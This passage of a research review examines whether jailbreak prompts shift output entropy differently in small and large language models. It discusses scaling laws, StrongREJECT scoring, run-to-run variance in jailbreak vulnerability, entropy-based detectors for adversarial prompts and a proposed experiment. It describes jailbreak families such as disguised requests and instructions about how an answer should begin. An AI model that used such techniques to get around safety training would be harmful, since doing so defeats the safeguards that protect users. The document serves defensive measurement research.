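Kaplan and colleagues also call the offset "very slowly growing" and describe loss on the other texts as a power law in model size with a "nearly identical" exponent, so the offset may not be constant. If the exponents were exactly identical, the ratio of loss on unfamiliar text to loss on familiar text would stay constant as models grew, and the offset would shrink. For example, if a small model's loss rose from 2.5 on familiar text to 3.5 on unfamiliar text, a large model's might rise from 2.0 to 2.8, a ratio of 1.40 in both cases. A constant offset needs a slightly smaller exponent on unfamiliar text. The two patterns are hard to tell apart when the offset is small, but a constant offset would make the ratio grow with model size.

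Later work allows for either pattern. The Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, from a research institute at Harvard, relates a model's loss on a test text to its loss on its training distribution:

$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}\mid\text{train}}.$$

The two $E$ terms are the losses that would remain however much a model improved, and $K$ and $\kappa$ describe how improvement on one text carries over to the other. The offset is constant if $K$ and $\kappa$ are both 1, and otherwise changes as models improve. With $\kappa$ at 1, $E_{\text{train}}$ at 1.5, $K$ at 1.2 and $E_{\text{test}\mid\text{train}}$ at 2.3, the small model still goes from 2.5 to 3.5, but the large one goes from 2.0 to 2.9, a ratio of 1.45 instead of 1.50. If $K$ is 0.8 and $E_{\text{test}\mid\text{train}}$ is 2.7 instead, the large model goes from 2.0 to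 3.1, a ratio of 1.55.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how such gaps change with scale. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with computing budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. For a baseline text and a comparison text, they fitted the ratio of the losses as a function of computing budget $F$:

$$G(F) = \frac{L_{\text{comparison}}(F)}{L_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}.$$

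The constant $\gamma$ sets the initial gap. The ratio grows with scale if $\Delta\beta$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. A constant offset would therefore appear as a growing gap.

The gaps in loss between academic subjects shrank as budgets grew. In models trained on one of the datasets, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities questions. The difference shrank from 0.71 to about 0.05, and the ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03.

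With each tenfold increase in computing, the relative gap with US English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English and by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English. Across ten varieties, the gap tended to widen most where fewer English speakers were online when researchers collected the texts. Scale thus helped more with varieties that were probably better represented in the training data.

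Held and colleagues also separated the effects of model size and training data. When they enlarged the models without adding data, the relative gaps changed in much the same way as before. When they kept a model at 40 million parameters and gave it more data, all the varieties improved and the gaps stayed almost the same. The first case resembles the comparison between the two Llama 2 models, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens. It suggests that size alone can increase or decrease how much a shift worsens a model's predictions, depending on the text.

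But these changes are small. A tenfold increase in computing changed the ratio for varieties of English by less than 1%, while the 70B model's entropy ratios were 11% to 33% larger than the 7B model's. Jailbreak prompts may be a much bigger shift than a regional variety of English. Pretraining Llama 2 70B also took several thousand times as much computing as the largest budget Held and colleagues tested, so their trends may not extend that far.

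### Loss on given text and entropy of a model's own answers

All these studies of scaling measured loss on text that people had written. The Llama 2 experiment measured the entropy of answers that the models wrote themselves, which is a different quantity. If $p_i$ is the true probability of each possible next token and $q_i$ is the model's probability, the expected loss and the model's entropy are

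$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i .$$

The loss depends on how well the model's probabilities match the text, while the entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its own probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) makes the difference clearer by dividing the loss into two parts:

$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first part of the cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which shrinks as the model improves. The entropy of the model's own output is neither of these parts.

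The next table shows four cases with only two possible tokens.

| True probabilities | Model's probabilities | Loss (nats) | Entropy of the model's output (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Learning the true probabilities of the next token lowers a model's loss. It also lowers the entropy of the model's output when the next token is fairly predictable, but raises it when several tokens are about equally likely and the model started out overconfident. A larger model with lower loss can therefore be either more or less uncertain in its output.

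Loss and entropy are equal when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A pretrained model may come close to this on average for text like its training data, but safety training deliberately moves a chat model away from it. The chat model's stock refusals begin with very low entropy, even though few people on the internet would write those words. The explanation that jailbreak prompts add a constant amount of loss across model sizes is reasonable for a prompt's perplexity, which is calculated from loss on given text. Applying it to the answer also requires assuming that a higher-loss prompt makes the answer less predictable by about the same amount in each model.

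### Understanding a disguised request

A disguised request can exploit mismatched generalisation only if the model understands it. Larger models learn to read more kinds of text in pretraining, so more disguised requests will work unless safety training expands at the same rate. GPT-4 answered about a third of the encoded prompts that Wei and colleagues gave it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret most of them.

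Comprehension matters less for jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives. Wei and colleagues describe one family of attacks in which the prompt states the request openly and adds a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin. They suggest that the model follows this instruction because training penalised it for refusing harmless ones. Even a small chat model can usually follow such a simple instruction.

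The effect on entropy depends on how the smaller model responds when it misreads a prompt:

- It may say that it does not understand. Such replies tend to be short and uniform, so its entropy would rise little or even fall, and the larger model would have both the larger ratio and the larger rise in nats.
- It may answer a different, harmless question. That answer could be as long and varied as a harmful one, so its total entropy might be about the same as if it had understood.
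- It may write incoherent text, which is hard to predict and could have very high entropy. The smaller model would then have the larger rise.

Only the first response clearly produces a larger ratio in the larger model, and it does not fit the Llama 2 data. The 7B model's entropy on jailbreak prompts was higher than the 70B model's on every topic, and it was more than double the 7B model's entropy on the plain requests. Short, uniform replies would have kept its entropy low. The white supremacy prompt also has the most obscure wording of the three, so misreading should have widened the gap between the models' ratios there, but that gap was the smallest.

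The 70B model clearly understood the jailbreak prompts to some extent, since it could simplify them into something close to the original requests. Steindl and colleagues did not give the 7B model this simple comprehension test, but the prompts were in ordinary English, so the 7B model probably understood at least their general subject.

### Answers that comply but do not help

A model can stop refusing without giving a competent answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into a less common language worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. They found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark therefore scores the quality of an answer as well as whether the model refused:

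$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The first term is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and the two ratings range from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse but is rated 0.25 on both qualities scores 0.25, although it would be a complete success under a simple count of refusals.

Souly and colleagues then compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers, covering 17 jailbreak methods and four models. Scoring answers by searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the resulting ranking of jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). Rubenbauer and colleagues used a similar keyword search to count the jailbreak prompts that their models answered, so some of those answers may have been useless too.

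The researchers attribute the overestimate to a trade-off in which jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. In two experiments designed to isolate this effect, rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced the model's ability to respond to them. Some of the uncertainty after a jailbreak prompt may therefore come from the difficulty of answering it. If the smaller model has more difficulty, its answers should gain more entropy. That would work against the pattern that Steindl and colleagues report, but it could contribute to the 7B model's larger rise in nats. Measuring this would require scoring the quality of both models' answers alongside their entropy.

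### Size and uncertainty without attacks

Larger models may also be more or less uncertain than smaller ones on ordinary questions, which would affect the baseline for any ratio. Two studies seem to disagree about the direction, but they measured different things. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that larger models may be more uncertain, while *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports that they are less uncertain.

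Ye and colleagues tested nine open models or model series, including Llama 2, on multiple-choice questions. There were five tasks, with 10,000 questions each and six options per question. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of options that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. The more options the set needs, the more uncertain the model. The method works in four steps:

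1. Record the probability that the model gives to each option.
2. On half of the questions, calculate a score for the correct option. One of their two scoring rules is 1 minus the option's probability, so a high score means that the model considered the correct answer unlikely.
3. Find a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. With 5,000 questions, it is the 4,501st lowest score.
4. On the remaining questions, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold, and average the number of options kept.

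The conformal prediction threshold depends on how often a model is wrong and how confident it is when wrong, so set size can rank one model as more uncertain than another even when the first has lower entropy. Suppose model A always gives 0.95 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other five, but is right only 80% of the time. Its entropy is 0.28 nats, but its set must contain all six options to include the correct answer in 90% of cases. Model B gives 0.5 to one option and 0.1 to each of the others, and is right 92% of the time. Its set needs just one option, although its entropy is 1.50 nats.

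*The Origins of Stochasticity* compared 21 uncertainty measures, some based on token probabilities and others on agreement between sampled answers. The models, mostly from the open Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, wrote their own answers to trivia, school mathematics and programming problems, with or without reasoning first. Larger open models had lower uncertainty on every measure, which the paper calls an empirical scaling law.

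Both findings could be true of the same models. A larger model may concentrate its probability on fewer answers but also be more confident in its mistakes, which would lower its entropy but enlarge its prediction sets. The same overconfidence might also explain why Ye and colleagues found that instruction training tends to increase uncertainty, while Yang and colleagues found that alignment makes the next token more predictable.

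The 2026 result is more relevant to jailbreak experiments, which measure the uncertainty of free answers without correcting it for errors. It agrees with the Llama 2 experiment, where the 70B model had lower entropy on every kind of prompt. If larger models usually start with lower entropy, they will tend to have larger ratios whenever a prompt adds a similar amount of entropy at every size. But neither study tested jailbreak prompts, so they offer no evidence on whether those prompts add a similar amount.

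### Disagreement between separately trained models

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that epistemic uncertainty, measured as the disagreement between separately trained versions of a model, shrinks as models get larger. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

The effect is easiest to see with groups of models, where averaging predictions hides the disagreement between individual versions. When half of all trained versions answer a question with a certain yes and half with a certain no, the disagreement between single versions is 0.69 nats. If we average the predictions within randomly chosen groups, the disagreement between groups is 0.35 nats for pairs and 0.15 nats for groups of four. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches an even split and the disagreement between groups approaches zero, although the individual versions still disagree as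 much as before.

Kirsch showed this with 24 image-recognition networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. When he tested them on pictures of house numbers, groups of networks disagreed less with each other as he made the groups larger. Their disagreement also became a slightly less reliable way to tell unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

Kirsch suggests that one wide network may behave like a group of smaller networks, since each layer averages over many units. In simple networks trained to read handwritten digits, disagreement between separately trained copies fell as the networks became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on. Kirsch recovered some of the missing disagreement by dividing large networks into smaller parts and comparing them. This supports his explanation,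 although he acknowledges that others are possible. His evidence comes mostly from image recognition, so it may not carry over to language models.

If the collapse occurs in language models, a jailbreak prompt should cause less disagreement between separately trained 70B models than between 7B models. The entropy of a single model could show the opposite pattern. In the yes-or-no example, each single version has zero entropy, while a group of four has an average entropy of 0.54 nats, because disagreement within the group becomes uncertainty in its averaged prediction. If a large model works like such a group, its entropy should rise more on unfamiliar prompts than a small model's. The Llama 2 experiment did not find a larger rise in nats for the 70B model.

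Comparing Llama 2 7B with 70B doesn't cleanly test Kirsch's idea, because the larger model has also learned more and so has less to be uncertain about. His wider networks were hardly more accurate than his narrower ones, which made the effect of width easier to see. Measuring the disagreement between models directly would require several independently trained copies of Llama 2 at each size, but Meta has released only one of each.

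## How to compare models of different size

Testing these explanations requires models that differ in size but in as little else as possible. Two released chat models rarely meet that condition.

### What to hold fixed

The models should come from one family. For example, *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of chance in jailbreak attacks, varied the size of the attacked model within Meta's Llama 3 generation. The models should also have been trained on the same text and the same amount of it, which a shared family name does not guarantee.

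The larger model is usually also more capable. One way to separate size from capability is to compare the finished smaller model with a checkpoint from the larger model's training that has the same loss.

Safety training is harder to match across model sizes. Llama 2's chat training included rejection sampling, in which developers generate several answers to a prompt and train on the one that scores best. Touvron and colleagues generated these answers only with the 70B model, then trained the smaller models on them as well. This difference in training could affect how uniformly each model refuses, apart from any effect of size.

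If the measure is per token, the models must also use the same tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. If two models each have 60 nats of uncertainty over the same passage, but one tokenizer splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 150, the averages are 0.50 and 0.40 nats per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead avoids this problem.

An attack developed on one model tends to work better on that model, so the prompts should come from attacks that weren't tuned on any of the models being compared. All models also need the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message), temperature, truncation and numerical precision. Precision is easy to overlook. Researchers often compress the parameters of a 70B model to fit it on their hardware, which slightly changes its probabilities. The simplest way to control for answer length is to score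 the same number of tokens from every answer and report the whole-answer total separately.

### The choice of baseline

Measuring an uncertainty shift requires a baseline to compare with the jailbreak prompt, and three baselines are reasonable. An ordinary harmless request shows what the model's normal answers look like. A plain harmful request shows what the jailbreak technique changed, including any switch from refusing to answering. A harmless request in the same convoluted wording or wrapping shows how much uncertainty the wording causes by itself.

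The comparison method can change which model's output uncertainty appears to shift more. In an invented example, the jailbreak prompt produces an uncertainty of 0.80 nats per token in a small model and 0.60 in a large one.

| Baseline | Baseline entropy, small | Baseline entropy, large | Rise, small | Rise, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Plain harmful request | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
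| Harmless request in jailbreak wording | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The jailbreak prompt raises the large model's uncertainty more than the small model's only when the baseline is the plain harmful request, which the large model refuses in very uniform words. Compared with an ordinary harmless request, the jailbreak prompt raises uncertainty by 0.25 nats in the large model and 0.30 nats in the small one. Odd wording alone accounts for 0.15 nats of the large model's rise but only 0.05 nats of the small model's.

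The Llama 2 results are sensitive to the baseline too. Measured from the plain request, the 7B model had the larger rise in nats and the 70B model the larger ratio on all three topics. Steindl and colleagues also measured entropy on the simplified prompts, and using those as the baseline gives a different pattern:

| Topic | Rise, 7B (nats) | Rise, 70B (nats) | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
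| Fake news | 125.8 | 139.9 | 1.59 | 2.15 |
| Bomb-making | 129.2 | 153.4 | 1.71 | 2.64 |
| White supremacy | 244.0 | 155.7 | 2.68 | 2.18 |

With simplified prompts as the baseline, the 70B model has the larger rise and ratio on fake news and bomb-making, and the 7B model has the larger rise and ratio on white supremacy. The differences in nats on the first two topics are within sampling error, at 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors. The reversed ratio on white supremacy is 2.9 standard errors from zero, by the same approximation as before. Simplified prompts are not an ideal baseline, but the reversal shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of baseline.

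Neither Steindl and colleagues nor Rubenbauer and colleagues tested harmless requests in jailbreak wording. This control is easy to make and would separate the effect of odd wording from the effect of harmful intent. The rules used to disguise a request for bomb-making instructions would work equally well on a request for baking instructions. Both requests should call for the same kind of answer, because instructions can be worded in more ways than a single fact. The experimenter also has to count refusals of the harmless version, since strange wording may make a cautious model refuse it too.

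*MirrorShield* (2025), a jailbreak defence, uses the related idea of comparing each prompt with a "mirror" prompt. It measures attention entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its attention over the tokens it has read, so its results are only weak evidence of uncertainty in the answer.

### One checkpoint per size

Most jailbreak studies test one checkpoint (a saved version of a trained model) of each model. Training is partly random because a random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) measures how much this randomness affects refusals.

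Chang and colleagues started from 25 data recipes, each a way of selecting and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, they used three 1B models pretrained on the same number of tokens with different seeds. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated the share of answers to each prompt that did not refuse.

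Correlating these rates across prompts shows whether two models are vulnerable to the same attacks. After a correction for sampling noise, models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Models from different runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models trained on different data at 0.779. Repeating the pretraining therefore lowered the correlation much more than changing the data did. The gap between the first two correlations also appeared at 150M and 300M parameters.

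Models trained with the same seed can still differ. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with one another and with the original, because small differences in computation grow during training.

These correlations concern which prompts succeed. The data recipe mattered more for how often a model fails to refuse overall, accounting for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the repeat of safety training. Comparing two recipes using one model from each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models from each recipe.

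Comparing one model of each size makes it hard to separate the effect of size from chance differences between models. Using one model's non-refusal rate to estimate the average for its training recipe gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. If larger models vary as much, the difference between two sizes with one model each has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a gap of up to about 9.5 points could easily be chance. Testing more prompts would not reduce this error, because it comes from having only one model of each size. Three pretraining runs per size would lower the 9.5-point threshold to about 5.5 points.

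The absolute rates are less reliable than the correlations, because the automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 0.528, which Chang and colleagues lowered to 0.278 after an audit. In human labels for four of the models, agreement was still closer within a pretraining run than between runs.

Chang and colleagues measured refusals, not entropy, so nobody knows how much the uncertainty shift varies between runs. It probably varies somewhat, because refusals and compliant answers often differ in entropy. Fairly small variation would be enough to affect the Llama 2 result. If the entropy ratio had a standard deviation of 15% between runs, the gap between two single models of the same size would have a standard deviation of about 21%, and the 70B model's combined ratio was only 23% above the 7B model's.

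Using only three prompts is also a problem, because prompts that work on one checkpoint may not represent what works on models of that size in general. Among prompts that succeeded against one model at least nine times in ten, only 60.9% did so against a model from another training run on the same data.

Repeating training runs is much more practical with small models than with large ones, which take a lot of compute to train. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten 7B pretraining runs each took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor.

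### Standardising entropy

Models differ in their usual level of entropy, which makes raw readings hard to compare. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, express each reading relative to the model's behaviour on a fixed text. They record the entropy of the next-token distribution at every token of the system prompt, then take the median $m$ and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. For a token $t$ in the user's message, the standardised entropy is

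$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - m}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where the constant makes the denominator equal to a standard deviation if the readings follow a bell curve. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.

Suppose a small model has a median entropy of 2.0 nats and a median absolute deviation of 0.5, while a large model has 1.0 and 0.3. A token at 3.0 nats in the small model and one at 1.6 in the large model both score 1.35, so standardising treats a rise of 1.0 nat and a rise of 0.6 as equal. This puts the models on a common scale, but they could rank differently on it than on other scales, and a model with unusually steady entropy will get high scores from small changes.

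Their detector adds up the standardised scores as the model reads the message and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

Brief spikes fade, while a lasting rise accumulates until it crosses an alarm threshold. For each of six models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested 1,012 harmful requests, each followed by an optimised string, and 1,012 harmless prompts. The strings came from five attack methods, some designed to produce fluent text. The harmless prompts had a similar perplexity distribution to the fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity was no better than guessing at telling the two apart. Matching perplexity is a practical way to compare prompts that are similarly surprising, though a question in another language can have the same perplexity as convoluted English without resembling it.

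The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, was 0.88 for Llama 2 7B and 0.87 for 13B. It was 0.82 for Vicuna 7B and 0.85 for 13B, and 0.91 for both Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. These pairs show no consistent effect of size, but the larger model in each pair is only about twice as big, and the scores varied more between parts of the data than between sizes. The detector also reads the user's message, so the results do not show how uncertain the answers were.

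The method's F1 scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt. On Llama 2 7B, a fifth of the prompts it flagged were harmless. The method worked better with the negative log-probability of each prompt token than with entropy (F1 of 0.87 against 0.82), so entropy was not essential to it.

The detector did worse on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one attack method and then tested on that method, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below that of a detector based on perplexity in short windows. Part of the fall is probably due to each test having far more harmless prompts than attacks, which lowers F1. *TERM* (2026), a defence that tracks attention entropy relative to the prompt, also reports that its signal fluctuates on harmless prompts and warns against treating a nonzero signal as a sign of harm.

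### Following entropy across tokens and layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally produces its next-token distribution only after the last one. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, giving a provisional distribution whose entropy can be measured. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used it to track entropy across the tokens of a prompt at eight depths in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

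The study compared simple summaries, such as mean entropy, with measures of trend. One trend measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. Entropy tended to fall on harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma. The table gives the AUROC for using monotonicity, measured about 69% of the way through the layers, to distinguish harmful prompts first from ordinary harmless prompts and then from harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

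| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts looked more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful. A baseline of harmless requests in jailbreak wording would expose the same confusion of wording and intent. The researchers did not compare the method with a simple baseline such as prompt length.

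The paper's "jailbreak" prompts came from three collections of harmful requests, and it reports no added jailbreak technique. It did not check whether any model complied. The Llama and Gemma versions it lists are pretrained models without chat or safety training, so refusal training cannot explain the signal in those two models.

Trend measures, such as the rank correlation between entropy and token position, are useful for comparing models of different size because multiplying every entropy value by the same factor leaves them unchanged. Nikolenko and colleagues found that mean entropy at the same depth was far less consistent between models. On one pair of prompt sets, the AUROC of mean entropy ranged from 0.617 to 0.889, while that of the rank correlation ranged from 0.793 to 0.826. They attribute the inconsistency to differences in tokenizer, scale and training data. Larger models usually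 have more layers, so a comparison should match relative depth, not layer number. Nikolenko and colleagues tested only one size from each family, so their results are not evidence about size itself, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

### Closed models

Closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service, are poorly suited to this comparison. Rubenbauer and colleagues say that most commercial services, such as OpenAI's, return log-probabilities, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that some return only text. Access to log-probabilities can differ between models from the same developer and change over time, so researchers have to check it for each model.

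Partial access to a model's token probabilities may not be enough to calculate entropy. Suppose a service returns only the most likely tokens, which together account for 95% of the probability. The remaining 5% adds 0.15 nats to the entropy if it belongs to one token, but 0.73 nats if it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. The difference is larger than the typical per-token entropy of many answers.

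Semantic entropy can still be measured on closed models because it needs only sampled text, but developers of the leading ones generally do not publish parameter counts. A name like "mini" may indicate which of two models is smaller, but not how much smaller it is or whether the two were trained the same way.

### A concrete design

The models that Chang and colleagues released are a good starting point. For one data recipe, they trained 12 models at each of three sizes (150M, 300M and 1B), from three pretraining runs per size and four repeats of safety training. The experimenter would first need to check how much text each size was pretrained on. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

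1. Choose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that call for similar kinds of answer.
2. Write each request plainly and in four jailbreak forms, one for each general type of attack. This gives 1,000 prompts.
3. Sample 20 answers to every prompt from all 36 models, at temperature 1 and without truncation. The total of 720,000 answers is about 4% of what Chang and colleagues collected.
4. Record the per-token entropy over a fixed number of tokens, the total entropy, the answer's length, whether it refused and how useful it was.
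5. Average the 20 answers to each prompt, then analyse the averages with a mixed-effects model.

A mixed-effects model estimates general effects, such as that of size, while allowing individual models and requests to vary around them. For the harmful requests, let $y_{mrw}$ be the average entropy for model $m$, request $r$ and wording $w$. Let $S_m$ be the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, and let $J_w$ be 1 for jailbreak wording and 0 for plain wording. Then

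$$y_{mrw} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_m + \beta_2 J_w + \beta_3 S_m J_w + (a_m + c_m J_w) + (b_r + d_r J_w) + \varepsilon_{mrw}.$$

The main coefficient of interest is $\beta_3$, the interaction between size and prompt type, which measures how much the rise in entropy changes when a model has ten times as many parameters. The terms $a_m$ and $b_r$ let the entropy level vary by model and request, and $c_m$ and $d_r$ let the effect of jailbreak wording vary in the same way. The last term is the remaining error. Models from the same pretraining run are not independent, so they should also share one term for entropy level and one for the effect of jailbreak wording.

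Without $c_m$, the analysis would wrongly treat hundreds of thousands of answers as independent evidence about size, although they come from only nine pretraining runs. Even with $c_m$, nine runs are few, so the interval for $\beta_3$ should include a small-sample correction.

Fitting the model to $y$ gives the interaction as a difference in nats, and fitting it to $\ln y$ gives it as a log-ratio. Experimenters should report both because the two can have opposite signs. For example, Llama 2's 7B and 70B models are one unit apart in $S$, and their interaction on fake news is −8.6 nats on the first scale and +0.28 on the second. Logarithms are unstable when averages are close to zero, so experimenters should decide how to handle such averages before seeing the data.

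An analysis that includes the harmless requests also needs terms for harmfulness and its interactions with size and wording. If the rise in uncertainty changes with size in the same way for harmless and harmful requests, the wording is probably the cause. If it changes with size only for harmful requests, the cause is more likely to be refusal or the harmful content.

Analysing only compliant responses would judge a model that refuses more often on a different, perhaps easier, set of requests. It is safer to analyse all responses first, including refusals, then repeat the analysis on prompts that models of every size usually complied with. Adjusting for length has a similar problem. A jailbreak raises total entropy partly by making responses longer, and the adjusted figure leaves out that part of the increase.

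A study could then run the same prompts on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat and record the missing answer lengths and refusal rates. Each of those sizes has only one pretraining run, but the variation between runs of the small models would give a rough idea of how large a difference between models to expect by chance.
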